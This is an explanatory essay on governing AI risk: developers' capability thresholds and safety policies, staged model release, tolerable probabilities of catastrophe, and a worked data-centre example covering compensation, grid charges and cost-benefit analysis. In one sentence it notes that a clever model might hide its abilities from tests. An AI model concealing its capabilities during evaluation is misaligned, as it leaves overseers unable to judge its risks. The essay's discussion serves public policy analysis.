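At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks from their models would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. Most developers use capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, rather than the probability of harm. Developers can test for this ability, but the chance that somebody uses it to kill people also depends on how many people would want to and how well society can defend itself.

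Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI recommend using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A company or regulator would decide how much risk is acceptable, work out which abilities would push a model past that level without safeguards, and then rely mainly on tests for those abilities. They think risk estimates are still too unreliable to decide a release on their own. Computing power is an even rougher guide to risk. The EU's AI Act uses it as a filter, presuming that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations may pose a systemic risk and needs closer scrutiny.

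Anthropic used to have something close to a fixed limit. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed it to deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the relevant capability thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. The company had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did.

Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. It wrote that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

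Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or greatly speed up AI research. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its relevant competitors can already make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. These promises therefore don't cover a close race in which some competitors are careless, and a limit may matter most in that situation.

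Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, requires regular reports explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy normally decide whether to go ahead. If the case for doing so relies heavily on the risk that other developers' models already pose, the board and a separate trust must also approve. This process is more open than many companies', but it replaces a limit with a weighing of risks and benefits.

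Anthropic can still pause in other circumstances, as it did in November 2026. It paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using newly trained AI to research future models. It did this less than two weeks after its stock market debut, so it was evidently willing to give up some revenue, but a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes.

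OpenAI has also moved away from a fixed stopping point. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes how the company's 2023 framework rated models from Low to Critical in four areas and took the highest rating as the overall one. OpenAI had to stop developing a model if it still rated Critical after safeguards. The April 2025 version requires safeguards before release for models with High capability, and also during development for models with Critical capability. Release depends mainly on whether the safeguards reduce the risk of severe harm enough, rather than on whether the benefits outweigh it. However, OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

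The release of GPT-6 Astra tested this approach. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classified it as its first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks. Two days later, the company began giving selected customers access. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full cyber abilities. OpenAI thus responded to the highest level with staged access and safeguards, and it judged for itself whether those safeguards were good enough.

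The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to keep a safety margin by acting before the estimated risk reaches the limit. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the margin has to allow for a model improving after its assessment, tests failing to bring out its full abilities, and people getting around the safeguards. Suppose a developer sets its limit at a model helping novices complete 50% of the steps towards a weapon, and its tests may underestimate this figure by 15 percentage points. The developer should act when the test result reaches 35%. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave out such a margin.

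### How much risk of catastrophe is tolerable

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping a rising bridge, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. But if the chance of a fatal crash were 1 in 10³⁰, refusing would be silly, since crossing a street is far more dangerous. Releasing an AI model that could kill everyone must likewise be unacceptable at some probabilities and acceptable at others, so there must be some highest tolerable probability.

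That probability is much harder to specify. A 1-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Häggström takes this figure seriously but doesn't think it settles the matter, because theorists still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest extinction risk a person would accept from AI their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2%. Häggström doesn't give his own figure, but says it is well below the current risk, which he judges to be more than 10%.

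He also warns against applying such a figure to each release. If every new model had a 2% chance of causing extinction, the chance that at least one of 35 releases did so would be:

1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 51%

Häggström's estimate of the current risk is a personal judgement, and many experts would put the risk far lower, but his argument about the burden of proof does not depend on that estimate. He thinks developers should have to show convincingly, before release, that the risk is small. But he argues that current tests cannot show this, because no finite set of tests covers everything users will try, and a clever model might hide its abilities. His standard would therefore stop the release of more powerful models until somebody finds a better way to test them, and he accepts this and thinks the companies should stop.

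Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to thinking of AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, since developers can reduce the risk. He is right that safeguards matter, but that is also a reason to have a limit, because a company that cannot release a model until the risk is low enough has a strong incentive to improve its safeguards.

### Are fixed limits a good idea?

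Limits are most useful against rationalisation. By the time a developer estimates a model's risk, it has spent heavily on training and has customers waiting, so it will be tempted to judge the risk acceptable. A council that is counting on a project's tax revenue faces the same temptation. A threshold made public beforehand is harder to move. Limits also protect people who take no part in the decision, such as the shopkeeper in Lagos, who cannot attend a hearing to argue for her safety.

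Critics reply that the numbers are arbitrary. For an event that kills 1,000 people, the UK's upper limit is 100,000 times higher than Switzerland's. The two limits cover different activities, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their thresholds from other industries or countries, and that few have worked out what level would be best. An arbitrary limit, such as a speed limit, can still be better than none, but only if it is roughly right, and nobody yet knows what level that would be for AI.

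A more serious objection is that limits can lead to more deaths. If the town's data centre also sped up medical research and saved an average of 20 lives a year, a limit on catastrophic risk would still forbid it, and eight more people would die each year than if the town had approved it. Aaronson accepts a 2% risk partly because he hopes AI will protect humanity from other dangers.

One answer is to count lives saved as well as lives lost, but only when the evidence for both is equally good. A water utility that repairs its software with Mythos can point to specific flaws it has fixed, while a general promise that more computing will cure diseases should not count. Even then, a regulator might reasonably refuse to weigh ordinary deaths and deaths in a catastrophe equally, if the catastrophe could also destroy the institutions people need to recover. When the case for an exception is very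 strong, a legislature could publicly raise the limit for everyone, rather than let a company exempt its own project.

The hardest objection to answer is that developers set their own limits. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate, although Anthropic presents itself as an example for the industry. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in aviation the regulator, not the companies, decides how often catastrophic accidents may happen.

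AI regulators should do the same, though an official limit would give companies a reason to produce low estimates of risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest having independent assessors check the estimates, or giving each assessor only one step of the path to harm. One might estimate how much a model helps people obtain a dangerous organism, and another how much it helps them release the organism. This would make it harder for any one assessor to adjust an estimate until the total fell just below the limit.

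## Looking for an arrangement that leaves everyone better off

If the invented town approves its data centre as planned, the 3,000 nearest residents each lose $2,500 a year and the other 17,000 each gain $1,500. The town's net gain is $18 million a year, so it can afford terms under which no resident loses. The council should look for such terms before it decides whose interests to sacrifice. It can ask the developer to move or redesign the building and to reduce any remaining harm, and it can compensate the neighbours or share the benefits differently. To reduce the risk to the rest of the world, it can ask the developer to limit who uses the computers.

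Preventing harm is often cheaper than compensating people for it. Suppose quieter cooling equipment would cost $2 million a year and halve the $12 million burden on the nearest residents. After their $4.5 million share of the tax revenue, they would lose $1.5 million a year instead of $7.5 million. The equipment would save $6 million a year in compensation, and residents would be able to sleep. Moving the building can also help, but a site further from houses may need a longer power line, which shifts the burden to people along its route.

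Ideally the developer pays for the equipment, since its project makes the noise. How much a town can get depends on how easily the company could build elsewhere. American law also limits what a council can demand. In *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), the US Supreme Court held that if a city requires an owner to give up land in return for a building permit, the demand must be roughly proportional to the project's effects. The court later applied the same test to demands for money, though a developer can still volunteer more.

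### Paying the nearest residents

Suppose the developer changes nothing, and the town pays each of the nearest residents $2,500 a year out of the tax revenue. This costs $7.5 million, or about $441 for each of the other 17,000 residents, who are still about $1,059 ahead. The nearest residents break even, so nobody in town loses.

| Yearly payment to each of the 3,000 nearest | Cost to each of the other 17,000 | Nearest residents end up with | Others end up with |
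|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | −$2,500 | +$1,500 |
| $2,500 | $441 | $0 | +$1,059 |
| $3,400 | $600 | +$900 | +$900 |
| $8,500 | $1,500 | +$6,000 | $0 |

Any payment from $2,500 to $8,500 leaves no resident worse off, so the win-win test doesn't determine how much to pay. At $2,500, the nearest residents get none of the town's $18 million gain, though they bear the site's burdens. At $3,400, everyone gains equally. The nearest residents also earn half the average income, which is a good reason to pay them at least $3,400.

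The $2,500 is only an average. Somebody whose bedroom faces the cooling equipment might lose $10,000 a year, and a flat payment would leave them far worse off. The council can't rely on asking people how much they lose, because they would have reason to exaggerate. A price guarantee helps, because the developer promises to buy any house within a certain distance at its value before the announcement. The owners who mind the noise most can then sell, and the rest can stay and take the yearly payment. David Boudet asked for something similar when he challenged the Fredericksburg council to buy his house. A guarantee does nothing for renters, so the yearly payment should go to whoever lives in the house rather than to its owner.

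A few people may still refuse at any price, as Richard Hilton seemed to in Hermantown. A council can aim for terms that nearly everyone accepts, but it then needs some other justification for overruling the rest.

Compensation also tends to shift burdens onto poor places. The $12 million is what the nearest residents would accept, and richer people would probably demand more. A developer that had to compensate everyone it harmed could therefore save money by building near poorer people. Each bargain might leave both sides better off, but poor neighbourhoods would still end up with most of the data centres.

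None of these payments reduces the 12 expected deaths a year outside the town. They could make the deaths easier to ignore, because neighbours who would have fought the project now have less reason to. The rest of the world would break even only if the added risk fell by two-thirds, from 1.5 to 0.5 in a million. If the company paid for checks on who rents the computers, and the checks reduced the risk that much, the project would no longer harm the world in total. But some people would still lose. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh note that two billion people have no internet access. Those people would bear the risk and get little from the services.

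### When an offer of money backfires

In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee interviewed 305 people in a part of central Switzerland that was a possible site for an underground nuclear waste store. They asked whether people would accept the store in their own community if parliament decided to build it there, and 50.8% said yes. When they asked the same people again, adding that parliament would pay every resident yearly compensation, acceptance fell to 24.6%.

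The offers ranged from $2,175 to $6,525 per person per year, so the $2,500 in the invented town would be near the bottom. The amount made no significant difference to acceptance. When the interviewers raised the offer for people who had refused, only one changed their mind. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee report in *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997) that acceptance also fell, from 41% to about 27%, in six north-eastern communities that were possible sites for a different store.

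Their explanation is that many people were willing to take the waste as a duty to their country, and that the offer of money weakened this motive, an effect economists call crowding out. People may instead have taken the offer as a sign of danger, but few respondents said they saw a connection between the size of the payment and the risk.

The survey's offers were hypothetical, and asking the same people twice may have made them suspicious of the second question. Wolfenschiessen, the village chosen for the store, later voted to host it when the developer offered real money, although voters in the wider canton rejected the project. The survey is therefore good evidence that money can fail to persuade people, but much weaker evidence that it usually puts them off. Similarly, Howard Kunreuther and colleagues (1990) found that tax rebates of up to $5,000 a year for 20 years made no significant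 difference to whether Nevada residents would accept a nuclear waste repository there.

Later work suggests that the form and presentation of the payment matter. *Compensating for Public Harms* (2002), by Carol Mansfield, George Van Houtven and Joel Huber, found that people preferred public goods to cash as compensation. *Community Benefits or Community Bribes?* (2017), by Benjamin Walker, Duncan Russel and Tim Kurz, found that support for a proposed wind farm was higher when residents were told that planning policy called for payments to the community, so that the money did not look like the developer's own idea.

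A bribe is a payment for setting aside one's judgement. An offer of compensation looks like a bribe if it arrives just before a vote, or if the developer makes it instead of answering questions about safety. A council can avoid this by first reducing the harm, then using a published rule to pay everyone who bears the remaining harm, whether or not they supported the project.

Offering payment for a data centre may also put less goodwill at risk, because few people seem ready to accept one out of civic duty. Switzerland had to put its nuclear waste somewhere, while a data centre mainly makes money for its owner. In a Gallup poll cited by Jefferson Public Radio, 71% of Americans opposed having a data centre in their own neighbourhood. Payment could therefore work better than it did in the Swiss survey, though nobody seems to have run the same experiment on data centres.

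### Agreements with developers

In a community benefits agreement, a developer promises a community money, jobs or other benefits, and local groups usually promise to support the project or at least not to fight it. An early and widely copied agreement from 2001 covered the entertainment district around the Staples Center in Los Angeles. The developer promised parks and affordable housing, and set a goal of paying a living wage in 70% of the jobs.

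The promises are hard to enforce if nobody checks them. The 2005 agreement for Atlantic Yards, a large development around a basketball arena in Brooklyn, called for an independent monitor, but the developer never hired one. Some of the groups that signed the agreement also took money from the developer, so it was unclear how well they represented their neighbours.

Data-centre developers have started to sign similar agreements. Lancaster, Pennsylvania, negotiated one in 2025 that covered noise, water and energy as well as money. Yorkville's $51 million comes from a simpler deal, which benefits the whole town rather than the nearest neighbours in particular. Steve Scalise, the House Republican majority leader, claims that tax revenue from Meta's data centre in Louisiana gave every teacher in Richland Parish a $50,000 bonus, according to The Western Journal's *Three Dems Voted to Shutdown Law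 Curbing Rising Electricity Costs*. He was arguing for data centres, and his figure needs checking. Even if it is right, the bonus does nothing for neighbours who are kept awake by the noise and aren't teachers.

An agreement for the invented town should say what the 3,000 nearest residents will get and who can sue if the money stops. It should also require the company to set money aside in case it leaves, as Hermantown's agreement does. It is still unclear whether such agreements leave neighbours better off or mainly help projects win approval. To find out, researchers would have to compare towns that signed them with similar towns that did not.

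### Making data centres pay for the grid

Governments have gone furthest in making developers pay for electricity. In July 2025 Ohio's regulator approved a tariff for AEP Ohio, the electricity company that serves Columbus. Large new data centres there must pay for at least 85% of the power they say they need, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Other customers therefore no longer risk paying for power lines to data centres that never open. Requests for new connections then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13, though many of the lost requests were probably speculative.

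Congress tried to spread this approach with the Ratepayer Protection Act. The bill proposed a standard under which data centres using 100 megawatts or more would pay the full cost of the power plants and lines built for them, with financial guarantees in case a project failed, according to Hindustan Times' *US House passes Ratepayer Protection Act*. But it only required state regulators to consider the standard. *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (Howland, 2026) reports analysts' view that the bill would "largely reinforce" what states were already doing.

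The House passed the bill 417–3 on 16 September 2026. Two weeks later it failed in the Senate, with 57 of the 60 votes it needed. Most Democrats opposed it as too weak, and their leader, Chuck Schumer, called it "totally optional", according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*.

On 3 December President Trump signed a stronger measure as part of a larger law, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA). Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026) explains the text its sponsors released in September, which the Senate later amended. Under that text, utilities could not charge other customers for costs that arise only because a large data centre has connected. The data centre would have to keep paying even if it left early. States could charge it more than this minimum and use the extra to lower everyone else's bills.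 The rules would apply to new sites that need at least 20 megawatts. The Senate kept that threshold in the version it passed, according to TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs*.

For electricity bills, this rule is close to a win-win. The data centre gets its power, and other customers should pay no more than they would have without it. Edwards (2026), in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, reports that Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the sponsors, expects data centres to pay about $55 billion towards transmission over a decade, $35 billion more than under current policy. If households received all the extra money, each would save about $27 a year.

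However, the rule may miss a large part of the cost. Most of the rise in household rates in Zhou and colleagues' Texas simulation came from higher wholesale prices. When a new data centre pushes up the price of power from existing plants, every customer pays more, and it is hard to charge the data centre for that increase. The federal rules on transmission charges will also take time. Under the September text, regulators could have taken about two and a half years to finish them.

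Making developers pay for the grid can also keep other customers' bills down but increase air pollution. The Nation's *Voters Just Rejected Data Centers and Big Tech*, an opinion piece opposing the law, argues that the new charges will encourage developers to leave the grid and build their own gas plants. Some were already doing so, as xAI did in Memphis. A regulator could prevent the added pollution by holding private plants to the same air limits as plants that supply the grid and including the harm from their exhaust in the costs developers must cover.

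BAAJA as a whole is not a win-win. It shortens the time people have to challenge projects on environmental grounds, limits who can sue and makes it harder for courts to block construction, according to WHDH's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*. Environmental groups say it also weakens clean-water protections and tribes' rights to be consulted, as Mother Jones' *Congress passes massive and controversial energy permitting bill* (2026) reports. A tribe could save a little on its electricity but lose some of its say over a project next to its land. Supporters can reply that faster permits will also bring more clean power, which would benefit nearly everyone, but a larger total benefit does not compensate the tribe for that loss.

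### The missing bargain

With a displacement rate of 0.5, the rest of the world would gain $40 million a year if the invented town refused its data centre, and the town would lose $18 million. If the rest of the world paid the town $25 million a year to refuse, both would be better off. That payment would be less than half a cent for each person on Earth, but no institution exists to collect the money and pay the town.

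A payment of $18 million would cover the town's net loss from not having the data centre, but not the losses of everyone in it. The 17,000 residents who live further away would lose $25.5 million, while the 3,000 nearest would save $7.5 million. If the town received only $18 million, the nearest residents, who are poorer, would have to hand over everything they had saved to fully compensate the others. It would be much fairer for the world to pay the 17,000 the full $25.5 million, which would still leave the world $14.5 million ahead.

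| Displacement rate (d) | World's yearly gain from refusal | Covers the town's net loss of $18m? | Covers the $25.5m lost by the 17,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $80m | Yes | Yes |
| 0.5 | $40m | Yes | Yes |
| 0.7 | $24m | Yes | No |
| 0.9 | $8m | No | No |

No bargain is possible once d exceeds 0.775. For a single town, d seems more likely to be 0.9, so paying the town to refuse would waste money. Paying many towns together, or a whole country, could be worthwhile because d would be lower. President Trump has claimed that "China will take any Data Center that we don't want", according to The Standard's *US Congress gets first post-'Blue Wave' crack at data centers*. That probably isn't true of every project, since companies that lose one American site tend to look for another. If it were, even a national refusal would achieve nothing.

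The opposite bargain is easier to make. If a data centre harms a town but benefits users around the world, the company can charge the users and pass some of the money on to the town. Nobody can charge people for preventing a catastrophe in the same way, because everyone would be safer whether or not they had paid, and most would leave the paying to others.

In 2007 Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, offered to leave about 850 million barrels of oil under the Yasuní rainforest if other countries contributed $3.6 billion, roughly half the oil's value. By 2013 they had paid about $13 million, and he withdrew the offer. Norway, however, has paid Brazil more than $1 billion to reduce deforestation, so such bargains are possible when one rich country is willing to pay for a benefit that everyone shares. Norway could also check the result from satellite images. Somebody who paid a town to refuse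 a data centre could check that it hadn't been built there, but couldn't see where the computing had gone instead.

A national government could pay the town, but it would have little reason to if it counted only the gains to its own citizens. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so their share of the $40 million gain is about $1.7 million, much less than the town would lose. Payments might also encourage towns that never wanted a data centre to invite one just to be paid to turn it away.

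Whether the world should pay the town is also debatable. Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that if bargaining cost nothing, people would reach an efficient outcome whoever held the legal right, and the right would only settle who paid whom. If the town has a right to build, outsiders must pay it not to. If outsiders have a right not to be endangered, the town must pay them $40 million for permission, which it would not do for a gain of $18 million. Either way, nobody builds the data centre. The shopkeeper in Lagos could reasonably insist on the second arrangement, because she should not have to pay strangers not to endanger her.

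### Releasing a model in stages

Staged access is a similar attempt to find terms that benefit everyone, but for releasing a model. The release of Claude Mythos Preview shows how some people can benefit from staged access while others wait.

The first 50 or so organisations gained most, because they had a head start on repairing their own software. Their customers also gained, without doing anything. Health systems were among those waiting, and Becker's Hospital Review reported in May 2026 that their leaders hoped to join.

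That month Anthropic began letting the partners share their findings with organisations outside the programme. The partners had originally asked for confidentiality, and a member of Congress, Josh Gottheimer, had urged Anthropic to reconsider it. Sharing the findings gives outsiders some of the model's benefits without giving them the model. This fits Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's view well, since a claim to benefit from a technology is different from a claim to use it. A hospital that learns of a flaw in its records system can press the supplier to fix it. But the same information helps an attacker until someone fixes the flaw. A hospital that cannot afford to replace its old software may also gain very little.

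On 9 June Anthropic released a public version, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that block its use for cybersecurity and other risky work. When a user asks it to find flaws in software, an older model answers instead, according to South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026). The public therefore waited about two months for most of the model's other abilities. A hospital outside the programme still could not use it to search its own systems for weaknesses.

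To be a win-win, the programme had to leave nobody worse off than if Anthropic had released nothing. The hospitals left out gained from repairs to software they share with the partners, but they could also have lost if criminals turned to them because the big companies had become harder to attack. Everyone bore some risk of a leak. Nobody can say whether the programme was a win-win, because we don't know how many attacks the repairs prevented or how many of the flaws criminals would have found anyway. It was probably better for most people than immediate general release, which would have given attackers the same abilities as defenders on the same day.

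Anthropic also chose who had to wait. It could make that choice fairer by publishing its criteria and counting how many people each applicant protects, so that a group of small hospitals could compete with a large bank.

### Small, locally governed systems

Audrey Tang and Caroline Green, who work together at Oxford, propose making AI systems smaller and putting communities in charge of them. Oxford's *Civic AI* sets out six principles drawn from the ethics of care: attentiveness, responsibility, competence, responsiveness, solidarity and symbiosis. A school, a clinic and a town would each have its own system, which local people could inspect, challenge and replace. Tang calls such a system a kami, after the Japanese spirits of particular rivers or groves, and runs one on a small computer with no internet connection.

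Communities would then cooperate through open standards and agreements that benefit each of them. For example, two towns that draw on the same aquifer could use their systems to find a pumping schedule that leaves both with enough water in the hottest weeks. Tang has tried something similar on Habermolt, a platform where people teach AI agents their views and the agents look for a position that the broadest group can accept. Among hundreds of agents, 85% favoured aligning AI through democratic processes rather than fixed values. This was easy to agree on because nobody had to give anything up. The two towns would find it harder to agree if there were not enough water for both.

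The proposal does reduce some risks. Tang wants systems that "break small", and a system that only schedules appointments at one clinic is very unlikely to cause a global catastrophe. In the invented town, a similarly limited system could also help the nearest residents explain what they are losing and compare the developer's offers.

It is much less convincing for a risk that crosses all communities. Suppose ten towns agree to refuse any data centre that does not check its customers. If the company needs only one site, a town that breaks the agreement can gain $18 million a year. Tang counts the freedom to leave as part of solidarity, and it does protect a town from a bad agreement, but here it would also let one town undo the protection the other nine had given everybody.

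The developers of the most powerful systems would not have to join the scheme. A thousand well-run local systems could not stop someone outside it from using a more capable system to start a pandemic, although they might help towns notice the outbreak sooner. Many of the small models that communities can run today also come from large developers, so the approach does not do away with large data centres. Civic AI's own description calls it an addition to existing safety work rather than a replacement, and that seems right.

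## Weighing the totals

If every available set of terms would leave some people worse off than refusal would, someone has to judge whether the gains justify the losses. Cost-benefit analysis expresses every gain and loss in money and adds them up. It is a form of the potential compensation test, so a project can pass even if its neighbours receive no compensation.

A regulator who applied British limits on mass deaths to the invented town's data centre would already have rejected it. Suppose instead that the regulator has no such limits and is still considering the project.

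### Cost-benefit analysis step by step

The analyst first lists the options. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guidance on appraising public spending and regulation, tells officials to keep "business as usual" on the list throughout as a benchmark. For the town, business as usual means refusing.

The next step is to put a money value on each effect. The town gets $30 million a year in tax revenue and the nearest residents bear $12 million in costs, which leaves $18 million. The rest of the world gets $40 million in services and bears 12 expected deaths. Valuing a death at $10 million means, for example, that 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, which comes to $10 million for each death prevented. It doesn't mean that anyone would sell their life for that amount. At $10 million each, the 12 deaths cost $120 million, so the rest of the world's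 net loss is $80 million.

With d as the displacement rate, approval is responsible only for the part of that loss that would not have happened anyway, so:

Total = 18 − 80 × (1 − d), in millions of dollars a year

The total is −$62 million if d is 0, −$22 million if d is 0.5 and +$10 million if d is 0.9. It breaks even at 0.775.

That break-even point is a switching value, the value of an assumption at which the recommendation changes. The UK government asks officials to calculate switching values for the option they prefer. If d is 0.9, approval stops being worthwhile once the added risk exceeds 2.75 in a million. That is less than twice the estimate of 1.5 in a million, which could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Approval also stops being worthwhile if tax revenue falls more than a third short of the forecast. Such shortfalls are common enough that British officials must raise their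 cost estimates and lower their benefit estimates, preferably by the average error in past forecasts.

Benefit-cost ratios and confidence intervals can both be misleading summaries of the result. At d = 0.9 the project has $34 million in benefits and $24 million in costs, a ratio of 1.4. Subtracting the neighbours' costs from the tax revenue first raises the ratio to 1.8, although the net gain is still $10 million. The UK government warns that confidence intervals often fail to capture rare, extreme outcomes, and here a 90% interval for the number of deaths in any year would run from zero to zero.

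Comparing only approval and refusal can also miss a better option, such as approval with conditions. Suppose the company would accept checks on who rents its computers, and these would halve the added risk and cost $5 million a year. If refused, it would build elsewhere without the checks.

| Total compared with refusal, $m a year | d = 0 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve as planned | −62 | −22 | +10 |
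| Approve with checks | −7 | +33 | +65 |

At d = 0.9, approval with checks is far better than refusal, because refusal mostly moves the project to a place that doesn't require checks. But a single town is least able to insist on checks when the company can easily build elsewhere, which is a good argument for a national rule.

### Weighting by income

So far, a dollar has counted the same whoever gains or loses it. But losing $1,000 does more harm to a poor household than to a rich one. Distributional weights allow for this by multiplying each person's gains and losses by:

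Weight = (average income ÷ the person's income)^η

The Greek letter η (eta) measures how quickly extra income loses value to people as they get richer. If η is 0, a dollar counts the same for everyone. If η is 1, a dollar counts twice as much for someone on half the average income as for someone on the average income, and if η is 2, it counts four times as much.

The nearest residents earn half the average income, so with η = 1 their $12 million in costs counts as $24 million.

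| η | Nearest residents' costs count as | Local gain | Total at d = 0 | Total at d = 0.5 | Total at d = 0.9 | Break-even d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $12m | $18m | −$62m | −$22m | +$10m | 0.775 |
| 1 | $24m | $6m | −$74m | −$34m | −$2m | 0.925 |
| 2 | $48m | −$18m | −$98m | −$58m | −$26m | none |

The result therefore depends on two contestable inputs, d and η. For any d between 0.775 and 0.925, the project passes without weights and fails with η = 1. A reasonable guess for d in a single town is about 0.9, which falls in that range.

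The table leaves the tax revenue unweighted because it goes into a public budget. But if the nearest residents do receive their $4.5 million share of it, that money should count double too. The local gain with η = 1 would then be $10.5 million, and the total at d = 0.9 would be +$2.5 million. Analysts who agree on d and η could still disagree about whether to approve the project, so the council should find out who will benefit from the tax before relying on either total.

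Governments differ on whether to use weights. American guidance issued in 2023 allowed them and suggested an η of 1.4, which would make the nearest residents' costs count as about $32 million, more than all the tax revenue. President Trump revoked that guidance in January 2025. The UK's 2026 guidance, by contrast, encourages officials more strongly than before to use weights where relevant, according to Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger*.

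The economist Arnold Harberger objected in 1978 that weights can make wasteful projects look good. With a weight of 2, a scheme that takes $100 from people on average incomes and gives $60 to the nearest residents would pass, because the $60 counts as $120. He preferred that governments choose projects without weights and help the poor in cheaper ways, such as through taxes and benefits. That is a good policy if governments provide the help. Weights hardly matter if the town pays each of the nearest residents the $2,500 they lose, but if it doesn't, the fact that it could have is no reason to leave their loss unweighted.

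### Whose lives count, and when

Koessler and colleagues point out that setting an acceptable level of risk involves value judgements about how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should matter and how to deal with uncertainty. The $120 million figure for the expected deaths involves further value judgements.

The figure of $10 million per life is American. People in poorer countries would pay less to avoid the same risk because they have less money. Average output per person worldwide is roughly a sixth of the American level. If the value of a life fell in proportion, the 12 deaths would cost $20 million, and the project would benefit the rest of the world by $20 million a year and pass at any displacement rate.

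Economists who wrote for the UN's climate panel in 1995 valued deaths in this way, and developing countries protested. The method is reasonable when people pay for their own safety. A poor country that spent as much on road safety as the United States does would have little left for food and schools, which its people may want more. But the shopkeeper in Lagos pays nothing here and the town never asked her, so her low income does not justify exposing her to more risk.

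Income weights with η = 1 would restore the $10 million, since the weight of six cancels the lower value. But an analyst would have to apply the same weights to the services. The services would count for much more if they reached people in poor countries, but hardly any more if most went to people in rich ones, as seems likely.

**Discounting** means giving effects less weight the later they come. The standard British rate is 3.5% a year for the first 30 years. According to the UK government's *Green Book supplementary guidance: discounting*, half a percentage point of this is for impatience, one point is mostly for the chance of a disaster unconnected with the project, and two points are because people are expected to be richer in future, so an extra pound will matter less to them.

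Richer people do not value being alive any less. The UK therefore leaves out those two points when discounting effects on life and health, and uses a rate of 1.5%. If the town's data centre ran for 20 years, discounting deaths at 1.5% and everything else at 3.5% would raise the break-even displacement rate from 0.775 to about 0.83. The choice of rate matters much more over longer periods. One death today counts as much as 31 deaths a century from now at 3.5%, but only about four at 1.5%.

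In 1928 the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey called it ethically indefensible to count later enjoyments for less merely because they are later. He would have removed the half point for impatience. The point for disasters is harder to reject, since some projects will be cut short. But it should not include the danger from AI when officials are judging AI. Otherwise, the more dangerous AI became, the less its later harms would count. HM Treasury's *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* includes an independent review of the British approach, which the Treasury commissioned after several stakeholders raised concerns.

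The next dispute is whether to count people not yet born. If humanity survives for another million years at about today's numbers, roughly 100 trillion more people will live. A 1-in-a-billion chance of extinction then means eight expected deaths among people alive today and an expected loss of 100,000 future lives. The philosopher Jan Narveson argued in the 1970s that we should make existing people happy but have no duty to create more happy people. On his view, those 100,000 people lose nothing, because they would never exist. Others find it hard to believe that the end of humanity would be no worse than the deaths of those alive when it happened.

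A government may not need to settle this. Longtermists, who think influencing the distant future is a central moral priority, have argued for spending more on preventing catastrophes because so many people could live in the future. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, reply that this argument goes too far, because it also requires extreme sacrifices from people today, and that a democracy cannot base its policy on it. They think standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more than governments do now. But standard analysis often ignores foreigners as well as future people. The Green Book, for example, defines social value as value to UK residents. How far officials may favour their own people is a separate dispute.

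### Catastrophes and tiny probabilities

In the totals so far, a tiny chance of 8 million deaths counts the same as 12 separate deaths every year. An analyst who thinks the catastrophe is worse, because society might not recover, could count each death in it double. The world's net loss would then rise to $200 million and the break-even displacement rate to 0.91.

Estimating the extra damage would be better than doubling the deaths. Somebody killed in a pandemic loses no more than somebody killed alone on a road, so any reason to give the pandemic death more weight has to come from what happens to everyone else. An analyst who counts the collapse of hospitals separately should not also double the deaths to allow for it.

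Very small probabilities create a different problem. Suppose someone claims that the data centre has a 1-in-a-trillion chance of causing extinction. With 100 trillion future lives at stake, that is an expected loss of 100 lives, about eight times the 12 expected deaths. Nobody can distinguish one in a trillion from one in a quadrillion, so the least reliable number in the analysis would decide the result. An equally speculative chance that the computers *prevent* extinction would reverse it.

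One response is to ignore probabilities below some level. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, because a healthy man of 56 had about that chance of dying in the next day and ignored it. By his rule, the town's probability of 1.5 in a million counts as zero. But 100 such data centres would together exceed the cutoff, so the cutoff, like a risk threshold, makes more sense for the total risk from AI than for each project. It is even harder to defend where there is a specific path to the harm, as there is from AI to a man-made pandemic.

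### How much risk could faster growth justify?

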